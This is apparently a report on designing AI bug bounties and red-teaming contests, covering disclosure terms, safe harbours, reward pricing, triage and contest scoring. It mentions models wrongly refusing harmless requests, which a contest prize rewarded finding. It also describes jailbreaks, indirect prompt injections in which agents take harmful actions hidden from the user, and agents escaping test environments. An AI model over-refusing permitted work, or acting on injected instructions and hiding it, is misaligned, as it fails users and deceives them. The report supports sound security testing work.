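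Even vetted finders can face legal risk when a flaw lets a model produce sexual images of children. Possessing such an image can be a crime even if an AI model generated it, so a finder who attaches one as evidence may break the law by reporting the flaw. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only one, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on this. Before testing starts, any bounty that covers an image or video model should tell finders not to send such material and tell them which authority to contact.

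### What finders may publish

Nine of the twelve systems in that survey allow public disclosure, including Google's, 0DIN's and OpenAI's bounty on the Bugcrowd platform. In practice this can mean publication only with permission. In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' "right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities", but asks them to tell nobody until they have its written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it.

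The two biology programmes are much stricter. OpenAI's April terms put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not reveal any jailbreak without its consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic's agreement also covers the questions, details of the safeguards and information about the models.

The EU code of practice bans retaliation against independent external evaluators and normally limits any delay in publication to 30 business days, or about six weeks.

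Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the code, and their secrecy terms probably do not breach it. The code protects evaluators who assess a model's risks, whereas bounty participants attack the safeguarded version for a reward. The distinction is not sharp, however, because both groups apply to the company and get free access. If a signatory counted its bounty participants as its independent evaluators, it would struggle to justify keeping them silent indefinitely.

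Some of the secrecy is reasonable because jailbreaks are hard to fix completely. A published method may work again after small changes, or work on another company's model. Nobody gains much from seeing the dangerous answers either. In such cases, there would be a strong case for applying the EU code's exception for a longer delay.

These reasons don't justify hiding everything. A finder could reveal that a universal jailbreak existed, when the company learned of it and how long the repair took, without helping an attacker. Without such facts, outsiders have to trust the company's claim that its safeguards worked. A better agreement would keep prompts, answers and questions secret while they remain dangerous, and allow the rest to be published after a fixed period such as the EU's 30 business days.

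Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline for serious software bugs to 30 days in 2027, because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Other people can rediscover jailbreaks too, which suggests that a finder's silence protects the public for less time than it used to. But the case for faster publication is weaker for jailbreaks, because publishing a bug pushes the vendor to release a patch, and a jailbreak may have no complete patch.

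### Legal protection

Testing a safeguard means trying to make the model do something that its terms of use probably forbid. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. A ban can be a bigger deterrent than a lawsuit, because the company can impose it quickly and easily, and the researcher can't continue without an account.

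A safe harbour should cover both legal action and account bans, but companies' promises often cover less. Anthropic's security policy rules out legal action against people who follow its guidelines, but the safe harbour clause does not mention account bans. The guidelines sensibly forbid testers to enter other people's accounts, keep data they come across or exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it. However, the safe harbour applies only to those who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", made a good-faith effort, so a researcher who has obeyed every guideline still depends on the company's opinion.

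HackerOne, which hosts that policy, recommends stronger protection for researchers in its *Safe Harbor* guidance. It advises that the company and the researcher try to agree on whether the research was in good faith, rather than the company deciding alone, and that they look to common standards if they cannot agree. It also advises companies to protect good-faith research by default, whether or not the researcher accepted particular terms beforehand, and not to withdraw protection afterwards.

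HackerOne introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It covers tests of model behaviour, including attempts to bypass safeguards, which a promise about "security research" might not. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it recognises the research as authorised and commits to take no legal action, make limited exceptions to restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. New programmes on the platform get the older safe harbour for conventional security research automatically but have to opt in to the AI one. A company that has opted in cannot switch it off without going through HackerOne's staff, which gives researchers some assurance that it will still apply when they report.

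A company that already has a security bounty can easily extend its safe harbour to research on AI models, instead of making a separate promise for AI. OpenAI did this in 2024 for research on model issues, although it did not generally pay for them. The extension protects people whose findings fall outside the paid scope.

A company cannot make promises on behalf of others, and HackerOne's AI safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The online shop can promise not to sue somebody who tricks its assistant, but the developer of the rented model could still close that person's account. The shop should get the developer's written agreement before inviting anyone to test, or limit the bounty to its own order lookup. 0DIN is in a more awkward position because it pays for attacks on other companies' models, and its payment does not oblige those companies to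 tolerate the test.

A company's promises also don't bind prosecutors. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced, four years before HackerOne's AI framework, that it would stop seeking charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. It is much less clear whether persuading a model to give dangerous advice counts as "security research", and other countries have their own laws. The terms of a bounty should state plainly what the company promises and what it cannot promise.

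### One report for several companies

HackerOne aligned its AI safe harbour with recommendations from Klyman and colleagues and from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper that Longpre also co-wrote. Longpre and colleagues have since developed FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting flaws. They found that existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used categories that did not match. Developers said they need to know the model's version, how the finder accessed it and where the finder was, but most forms record only the model's name. Only two recorded whether the finder had already published the flaw, which a company needs to know when deciding what to fix first.

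FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A yes to the third sends the finder to the proper authorities before they share any material. The answers to the first two determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and a thorough report can fill up to thirty.

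The finder can download the report or send it to several recipients at once, including developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents. The form does not store reports centrally. The customer who saw a stranger's order could send the report to the company that built the model and email the same file to the shop. The file is machine-readable, so each recipient can import it into its own system for handling reports.

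Longpre and colleagues developed the form with comments from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and researchers tried prototypes on real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that circulating reports widely is risky, because attackers can use a report of an unrepaired flaw. A finder should choose recipients much more carefully for a dangerous jailbreak than for a biased hiring model.

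Secrecy agreements can stop a finder from using the form. As written, Anthropic's agreement prevents a participant from telling another developer that the same jailbreak works on that developer's model, unless Anthropic consents. Under Anthropic's security policy, by contrast, researchers may report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, and the company promises never to restrict this. A closed bounty could make the same promise for jailbreaks, limited to confidential reports to the affected developers, and still keep the method from the public.

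## Setting rewards and handling reports

After writing a bounty's rules, a developer has to decide how much to pay for each flaw and who will read the reports. Reading the reports can be harder than setting the rewards. In 2026 several well-known software bounties stopped paying because reports, many of them written by AI, arrived faster than people could check or fix them.

### Pricing a flaw

Most price lists start from severity. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that use its platform, recommends at least $5,000 for a critical flaw in an AI system, $2,000 for a high-severity one, $750 for medium and $200 for low. For systems that people have already tested heavily, where the remaining flaws are presumably harder to find, it recommends $10,000, $5,000, $2,000 and $500.

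The reward should also depend on how widely the flaw applies. In HackerOne's sample table, exposing another user's sensitive information is rated medium and earns $1,500, while exposing such information broadly is rated high and earns $5,000. The customer who saw one stranger's order in the online shop would get $1,500, but she could expect $5,000 if she showed that the same question works for any order.

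Unsafe output needs a different pricing method because many prompts can lead to the same bad result. HackerOne recommends a fixed amount for each forbidden result, such as $250 for getting a model to produce an image containing blood when its rules forbid that. The company then knows what it will pay for each result, however many prompts can produce it.

The reward also depends on how many hours a skilled finder needs. If a finder expects to spend 40 hours, could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and has a one-in-four chance of being first with a valid report, they need a reward of $16,000 to break even (40 × $100 ÷ 0.25). The chance of payment matters as much as the hours. A company that publishes clear criteria and a list of known flaws raises that chance, so it gets more searching for the same money.

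Few bounties pay well by this measure. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on Anthropic's 2024 test of a prototype safeguard, which offered a top reward of $15,000. One such reward would equal $5 per hour of the group's work, so money was probably not the only attraction.

Finally, a finder may be able to sell a flaw to someone else. Sridhar and Ng (2021) found in *Hacking for good* that finance and retail companies received fewer valid reports than companies in other industries. This fits a theory of Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, that finders are less likely to report flaws that criminals can easily turn into money. But the differences were statistically weak, and banks may have fewer flaws to find.

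A company may not have to match a criminal's price, since selling to criminals is risky and many finders would refuse. According to HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes research with economists and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard, price alone does not control the market for undisclosed software flaws. The researchers thought that rewarding better tools for finding flaws would reduce attackers' stockpiles more efficiently. For an ordinary jailbreak, the rival offer may be legal, such as the $500 to $1,000 that 0DIN pays.

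### Does higher pay bring more valid reports?

Economists measure the response to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in valid reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. Sridhar and Ng estimated this elasticity at 0.1 to 0.2 for a typical programme, so a company that raised its rewards by 10% would get only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes between August 2014 and January 2020.

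Sridhar and Ng concluded that finders care mostly about things other than money, such as experience and reputation, and that small companies can therefore benefit from cheap bounties. That conclusion suits HackerOne, where Ng worked. Their data also left out severity, so a trivial flaw counted as much as a serious one, and they acknowledge that this probably made them underestimate the effect of pay.

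Better evidence comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most important products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left its lowest tier unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the bugs Google received before and after the increase, using 957 reported by 487 people.

| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
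|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Bugs in the most important products | 3.0 more | Not shown here | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The total number of bugs rose by about 37%, but the researchers could not firmly attribute this to the higher rewards. Their best causal evidence is for bugs in the most important products, which also had the largest increase in maximum rewards. Even there the numbers are small, as the very wide interval suggests.

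Raising rewards is expensive because the higher payments also go to people who would have reported anyway. Based on the averages in the table, Google's monthly spending on high- and critical-severity bugs rose from about $23,000 to $116,000. If the pay rise caused the whole increase of five or six bugs a month, each extra bug cost about $17,000, more than twice the average payment. That may still be worth paying to find a flaw that exposes millions of accounts.

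The higher rewards hardly changed the number of newcomers, but they attracted a small group of very productive ones, and existing participants found more bugs in the most important products. Wang and colleagues at Google suggest that some finders are professionals drawn by higher rewards, while most come across a bug by chance and would report it for a modest sum. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng much the same. This would explain how pay could have a small effect on a typical programme but a large one on the most valuable reports.

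Most other studies can't separate the effect of pay from other factors, because a programme that pays more may also be larger or better known. Since Finifter and colleagues in 2013, several teams have measured how many flaws finders report, but Wang and colleagues at Google point out that this kind of data gives little basis for causal claims.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that the rate of discovery falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*<sup>0.4</sup>, where *t* is the time since launch. A typical programme finds bugs at about 40% of its first-week rate by the tenth week, and at about 20% after a year. Later bugs earned more on average, but not enough to offset the difficulty of finding them, so finders moved to newer programmes.

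Sridhar and Ng also found that older programmes receive fewer valid reports. But they found no clear sign that new programmes take reports away from existing ones. They warned that earlier research may have confused cause and effect, because companies may launch bounties when existing ones are doing well.

These results suggest that a developer should spend extra money on the most serious flaws and raise rewards as the easy ones disappear. But they all come from ordinary software, and the main Google comparison was designed to end before AI tools for bug hunting became common in 2025. Jailbreak hunters may respond differently to rewards. A new model gives them a fresh target, so discovery may not slow as steadily as it does for an ageing website.

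### OpenAI's pay rise

In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty. Pogorelec reports that for findings rated medium to critical, the middle of the reward range is now, on average, over four times as high as before. OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI kept its maximum reward for exceptional findings at $100,000 before bonuses, the level it had set when it raised the maximum from $20,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. The new money goes to more ordinary findings and to bonuses for well-written reports, repeat participants, and testing new features.

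OpenAI wanted to encourage independent researchers to look for vulnerabilities. It pays extra for good reports because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) links the increase to growing worry about AI attacks. OpenAI's own engineers also use its models to find vulnerabilities, and the company announced that researchers from the outside firm Cathedral would join them for an internal "security sprint". OpenAI may therefore already know about the easier flaws that outsiders find.

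The company also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a reward, and paid the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. This is fair to people who reported just before the change, and it gives finders less reason to delay reporting a flaw when they expect rates to rise.

The increase applies to security vulnerabilities, not to jailbreaks in general, so someone who gets ChatGPT to give dangerous advice does not qualify for it.

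### What happens to a report

A report can go wrong at any stage between the finder's first message and publication. The last column lists signs that a manager, and sometimes an outsider, can look for.

| Step | What often goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Nobody takes responsibility for the report | The finder gets only an automatic reply |
| Reproduction | The triager tries too few times or uses a newer model | Finders can still demonstrate flaws that the company closed as "cannot reproduce" |
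| Duplicate check | The triager treats two different flaws as one | The "duplicate" still works after the company fixes the original |
| Severity | Triagers apply different standards | Similar reports earn very different rewards |
| Payment | The company waits for a complete repair | Finders with valid reports wait months for their money |
| Partial fix | The company blocks only the reported wording | Reworded versions of the same attack arrive |
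| Retest | The tester stops after a few clean attempts | A "fixed" flaw comes back |
| Disclosure | The company stops answering | The finder publishes without warning |

When a report arrives, somebody should record the full conversation, the model version and the settings, and name a person to handle the report. Most reports to Google lead to no bug, according to Wang and colleagues, but a single good one can lead to several bugs that different product teams have to fix.

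Reproducing a flaw can take many attempts when a model's answers vary. If the shop's assistant leaks an order in 5% of attempts, a triager who tries ten times will miss the leak 60% of the time. The model can also change while the triager is working. HackerOne recommends that companies freeze non-critical updates to an AI system during a bounty and announce emergency patches promptly.

OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its 2023 bug bounty partly because investigating them takes a great deal of specialist research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

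Google treats software bugs as duplicates when they come from the same underlying problem. With an AI model, the underlying problem is often unclear. Two prompts may look alike and exploit different weaknesses, or look different and exploit the same one. One practical test is to fix the first flaw and try the second prompt again. If the prompt still works, whoever reported it has a good claim to a reward.

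Slow repairs also produce more duplicate reports, because other people can keep finding a flaw until the company fixes it. In Sridhar and Ng's data, the median time to resolve a report was 52 days, so a finder can spend a week on a flaw that someone else reported a month earlier.

Severity ratings are hard to apply even with written examples. HackerOne's sample table lists a leaked system prompt both as a high-severity flaw worth $5,000 and as a low-severity one worth $500. The difference seems to depend on whether the prompt contains anything sensitive, which a finder may not be able to judge. A company can reduce disputes over ratings by having two people rate a sample of reports separately and publishing examples where they disagreed.

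A company should pay for a report of a model flaw once it has confirmed the report, without waiting for a fix that may never be complete. According to SecurityWeek, a report must also include clear recommended steps or mitigations to earn the top reward in OpenAI's safety bounty. That is a demanding requirement for someone who cannot see how the model works.

After a partial fix, a tester should try reworded versions of the attack as well as the original, and make enough attempts to catch a rare leak. If a fix reduces the shop's leak rate from 5% to 1%, a tester who makes sixty attempts will still see no leak about 55% of the time and may wrongly close the report. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a leak, which a script can run overnight. The tester should also check that customers can still ask about their own parcels, since a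 filter that blocks every question about orders would also pass the leak test.

The company should then tell the finder what it changed, how often the attack still works and when they may publish. A finder who knows that a flaw is only partly fixed is less likely to publish a method that still works.

### The flood of AI-generated reports

On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, which covers software such as the Go programming language. Google said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Rewards had ranged from $100 to $31,337 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

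The pause is only partial. Google still accepts reports about the programme's supply chain (the systems and components that go into building the software), and it directs flaws closely linked to its AI products to its separate AI bounty. Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027, so the programme may not reopen then, although Poireault writes that it is suspended until 2027.

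Google had tried a milder remedy first. In March, it warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026) reports that the open-source programme would no longer accept AI-generated reports, but in the statement it quotes, Google demands only "higher-quality proof". The change did not prevent the pause six months later.

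Other programmes had stopped paying rewards earlier in the year. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January after a flood of AI-generated reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for flaws in open-source software, later paused its payments. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the Node.js project stopped offering rewards as a result but still accepted reports.

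Bounty platforms were under the same pressure. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounties, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false or low-quality.

Valid reports can also overwhelm maintainers. HackerOne said the Internet Bug Bounty was paused because AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. ThreatCluster's *Increased AI-Generated Security Reports Overwhelm Open Source Maintainers*, a summary of reporting by The Register, says curl's founder later saw far fewer worthless reports but more credible ones, which still strained the maintainers. Worthless reports may have fallen because curl stopped paying rewards or because AI tools improved. Better filters won't help a project with too many real flaws to fix. It needs money for repairs,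 and Google now points finders to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source code.

### Remedies and their costs

Organisers have tried many ways to reduce the number of bad reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes all the rules below except GitHub's split into public and private bounties and the changes to pay. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) covers the split. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (ThaiCERT, 2026) reports that Google moved its Android and Chrome rewards towards quality and real-world impact.

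| Remedy | Who has tried it | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Require a working demonstration | GitHub | Some flaws are illegal or dangerous to demonstrate |
| Limit newcomers to one report a day until their first payment | Immunefi | Someone with several real flaws has to wait |
| Take a deposit and keep it if the report is spam | Cantina | Shuts out people who cannot risk the money |
| Set limits by track record | Code4rena | Favours people who are already established |
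| Withhold payment until a person has enough valid reports | Sherlock | Someone who finds a single flaw may never be paid |
| Ban people who submit junk in bulk | Bugcrowd | They may return under another name |
| Refuse reports from people with no track record | Node.js | Loses people who find a flaw by accident |
| Run separate public and private bounties | GitHub | The private group may miss what an outsider would notice |
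| Pay more for good reports | Google, OpenAI | Does little by itself to stop bad ones |

Strict rules can also stop good reports. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, which work like passwords for computer systems. Triagers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that the keys could be exploited, and getting it would have meant attacking someone's system.

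Organisers accept such losses because checking reports is expensive. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports a month, each takes an hour to check at $100 an hour, and 3% are valid. It would spend $100,000 a month to find 30 valid reports, or about $3,300 each, before paying any rewards.

Now suppose that requiring a demonstration cuts the total to 200 reports but also deters six of the 30 valid ones. Checking costs fall to about $830 per valid report, and the programme saves $80,000 a month. Ignoring rewards, the rule is worthwhile only if each missed flaw would cost less than about $13,300 on average. It probably makes sense for a shop whose assistant sometimes swears at customers, but it would be reckless for a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon.

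Oyama and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which finders race attackers to discover serious bugs. Finders take part only if the expected reward covers their costs. Rules against spam raise finders' costs but not attackers', because attackers don't use bounty platforms. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert finders from about 26 to 9. If checking reports costs nothing, the company's total costs rise by 9%. As checking gets more expensive, the loss shrinks and eventually becomes a saving. The more a company could lose from an attack, the more expensive checking must be before stricter rules save it money.

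The model probably makes the rules look worse than they are, because Oyama and colleagues assume that the number of reports depends on how hard experts search and leave out the surge of AI-generated submissions. A rule that mainly deters people who submit junk could save a lot of checking while driving away few experts.

For jailbreaks, a developer can automate much of the first check. A finder could enter a prompt in a form, and a script could run it fifty times on the right version of the model and forward it to a person only if it gets past the safeguards. Finders wouldn't need to pay a deposit or have a track record. Someone would still have to judge whether the answers were dangerous. A prompt that works 1% of the time would fail the check more often than not, so finders would need a way to ask for a longer run.

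## Running a contest or a judged prize

A contest needs more preparation than a standing bounty, which the developer can revise later. Changing a contest's rules halfway through is unfair to entrants who planned around them, so the organiser has to have the targets, models, scoring rule, entry conditions, prizes and judges ready before the contest opens. The organiser also needs a plan for the data, because a successful contest can produce thousands of working attacks.

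### The largest contests so far

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, has run several of the largest contests on an online platform called the Arena. In March 2025 it opened a month-long challenge on AI agents, with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor. Entrants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, for example by trying to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. The organisers published the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

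Late that year Gray Swan held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where attacks reached agents through emails, web pages and code. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the entries.

DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, held two earlier events on models that are now obsolete. In 2023, visitors tried to provoke bad answers from models built by eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). In 2024, the organisers asked for written reports on a single model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes that event.

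| Contest | Entrants | Entries | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations; 2,702 of 6,384 submissions accepted | Points on a board | Entrants found it hard to make models break their own rules and easy to make them state falsehoods |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 | 200 written reports | $7,400 paid, of $10,000 available | The developer corrected the model's documentation |
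| Agent challenge, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts; about 62,000 succeeded | $171,800 | Every model failed in every scenario; 1.47% to 6.49% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 attempts; 8,648 succeeded | $40,000 | Every model failed at least once; 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model |

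The 2023 counts come from *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, which gives an acceptance rate of 45.39%, although its own counts work out to 42.3%. ITPro Today reported the main finding.

For the agent challenge, Gray Swan (2025) calculated the attack success rate by dividing successes by attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest model to break and Llama 3.3 70B the easiest. The organisers' paper gives a much higher overall rate of 12.7%, apparently because it counts user sessions rather than attempts. An organiser should choose one measure beforehand and use it everywhere. In the later contest, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the differences between models did not consistently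 match differences in capability.

Gray Swan repeated the prompt injection contest five times between January and August 2026, according to the developer Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its biggest contest, IPI Black (short for indirect prompt injection), opened on 20 October and offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported these terms on launch day, before there were any results. IPI Black wasn't the largest AI red-teaming challenge by prize money, though Reflection AI calls it the largest and most realistic to date. OpenAI had offered $500,000 in 2025 for flaws in one of its open-weight models, which anyone can download.

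### Choosing targets and freezing the models

Each target should be an outcome that a judge can recognise without guessing what the organiser meant. Every scenario in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena specified the user's harmless task, the place where an attacker could insert text, the forbidden action and the criteria for success. The online shop could write, "The assistant gives a logged-in customer the name or address of anyone else." It should then test the target with a few people. Dziemian and colleagues ran a preliminary round of four scenarios and left it out of their results.

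The scenarios should also vary. The computing company Lambda ran a contest called AgentBeats Security Arena with the University of California, Berkeley, and analysed 1,433 winning attacks. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that many of the attacks weren't specific to one kind of agent. An attack that worked on an assistant that approves expenses also worked, reworded, on one that orders supplies. An organiser with twenty scenarios about parcels would probably learn less than one with five about parcels, five about refunds and so on.

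Once the contest opens, nobody should change the models or their safeguards. The organiser also has to check that they are set up correctly. At DEF CON in 2024, the judges discovered while reading reports that the model's safety filter was more permissive than they expected. The filter only prompted the model to refuse, though it could have replaced the answer with a refusal. Many of the entrants' reports were really about this setup.

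Comparisons between models are unreliable if some join late, and they also depend on each model's settings. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 towards the end of the agent challenge, and it received about 14,000 attempts, while every model present from the start received at least 57,000. For the prompt injection contest, the organisers switched off extended reasoning on most models so that models without it wouldn't be at a disadvantage, but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking therefore compares models as the organisers configured them, which may not be how customers use them.

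In a contest between several companies' models, hiding the names stops people from attacking only the famous ones or the ones with a bad reputation. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* warned that anyone who tried to identify a model risked disqualification. The prompt injection contest also gave each entrant a different set of codenames, so that nobody could tell a friend which model was weakest. It started each person on an effectively random model, and most models ended up with 130 to 160 attackers. A shop that is testing only its own assistant doesn't need these measures.

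### What a scoring rule makes people look for

Suppose the shop runs a small contest with $10,000 in prizes and three entrants. Within an hour, Ben finds two simple ways to extract a fictitious customer's address, and then he stops. Ana finds one of the same two the next day and rewords it until it has worked forty times. Chloe spends most of a week studying how the assistant handles returns and gifts, and finds three ways nobody else has thought of.

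| Entrant | Leaks | Methods found first | First leak | Prize if the shop pays per leak | Prize if the first leak wins | Prize if the shop pays per new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 0 | Day 2 | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | Hour 1 | $1,200 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | Day 6 | $800 | $0 | $6,000 |

Entrants will also change their behaviour to suit the rule. If the shop pays per leak, Chloe earns $800 for a week's work, and next time she will do what Ana did. If the first leak wins, everybody tries the obvious weaknesses in the first hour and then has no reason to stay. Paying per new method gets the shop the most information, but somebody has to decide whether two methods are different, and entrants will try to pass off one as two. A method that works once in a hundred attempts also earns as much as one that works every time.

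A small, varied set of attacks may be more useful to a developer than a large set of similar ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each collection and attacked both versions in new ways. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed 19 of 40 tests, compared with 11 for the other. Three of the four setups showed the same pattern. Forty tests is a small sample, and software may repeat itself more than people do, but a contest that pays by volume gives people a reason to submit many similar attacks.

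This happened within a day at DEF CON in 2024. The organisers at first rejected reports that showed only a single bad answer, which frustrated entrants. They then offered $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Entrants sent in large numbers of jailbreaks that they could mass-produce to collect $50 each, and at the end of the first day the organisers stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks.

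One security engineer disliked both the original refusals and the later change. He still won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small early payments. They recommend keeping some recognition for single examples, with limits. One simple limit would be three small awards per person.

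Gray Swan avoided the problem in the agent challenge by counting only one success for each combination of entrant, model and scenario. Entrants earned nothing for rewording a successful attack on the same target, so they had to move on to targets they hadn't yet beaten. The two hardest models to break received the most attempts. But the rule also capped the score. The top five entrants tied on 924 successes (21 models times 44 scenarios), so they had probably beaten every model in every scenario. Speed decided their order, so the ranking didn't show which of the five was the most skilled.

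Organisers could separate the best entrants by giving extra points for breaking the hardest models. A success against a strong model is also better evidence of a widespread weakness. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the target model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

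A tie-break rule can influence how people compete. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, the participation agreement for a contest run by the mobile phone industry's association, promises no penalty for failed attempts but separates tied entrants by the share of their submissions that succeeded. An entrant near the top therefore has reason to hold back doubtful submissions, even though one of them might teach the organiser something.

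### Dividing the prize fund

Gray Swan split the $171,800 for the agent challenge into five parts, each with its own rule.

| Amount | Who received it | What it encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| $86,000 | Those who beat the most combinations of model and scenario | Attacking every model |
| $45,000 | Everyone, in proportion to successes, if their total winnings reached $100 | Continuing without a hope of the top places |
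| $25,800 | $300 to the first person to beat a given model in all of a week's scenarios | Concentrating on models that nobody had fully beaten |
| $10,000 | The 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models wrongly refused | Finding models that were too cautious |
| $5,000 | The first 50 newcomers to succeed, at $100 each | Joining |

The second part is a shared pot. In the rules' example, 3,000 successes would earn $5 each, while 15,000 would earn $1 each and any after that would earn nothing. The prize for wrongly refused requests is a good idea that few contests seem to have copied. Without it, a model could rank well by refusing nearly everything.

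Only 161 people won money, fewer than one entrant in ten. The top ten took about $54,000, or 31% of the fund. The person in fourth place earned the most, $9,262, while the overall winner made $7,332. These are modest sums for a month of highly skilled work, though the top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute.

Under the rules, new scenarios and models also came out every week. An entrant who joined in the third week could still win something, which isn't true of a contest with a single cumulative ranking. Weekly prizes make most sense in a contest that lasts a month. For the shop's two-week contest, one ranking and a few small prizes for newcomers would be enough.

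### Entry conditions

Contest organisers restrict access to dangerous material much as bounty organisers do. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that models on the public Arena always have their safeguards on. The company also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards. Only vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements can take part in these.

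When a contest tests agents, the organiser also has to protect outsiders, because an agent that escapes from the test environment could do real damage. Gray Swan builds simulated environments, tests with outside help whether an agent could escape, and watches for signs that one has. Its rules require a person to be in control of each agent under test. If it catches someone ignoring a misbehaving agent, it bars them from that contest and future ones.

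Other conditions protect the entrants. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, ran a contest on recognising extremist propaganda in images and admitted only adults who had signed a waiver on the use of the data. It offered no beginners' level because of the material.

Organizers can set strict conditions more easily when many people want to enter, but the number who do may be falling. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical preparation, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000, but only because the company works to keep members interested. The company now offers permanent beginners' challenges and training certificates.

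### Judges and appeals

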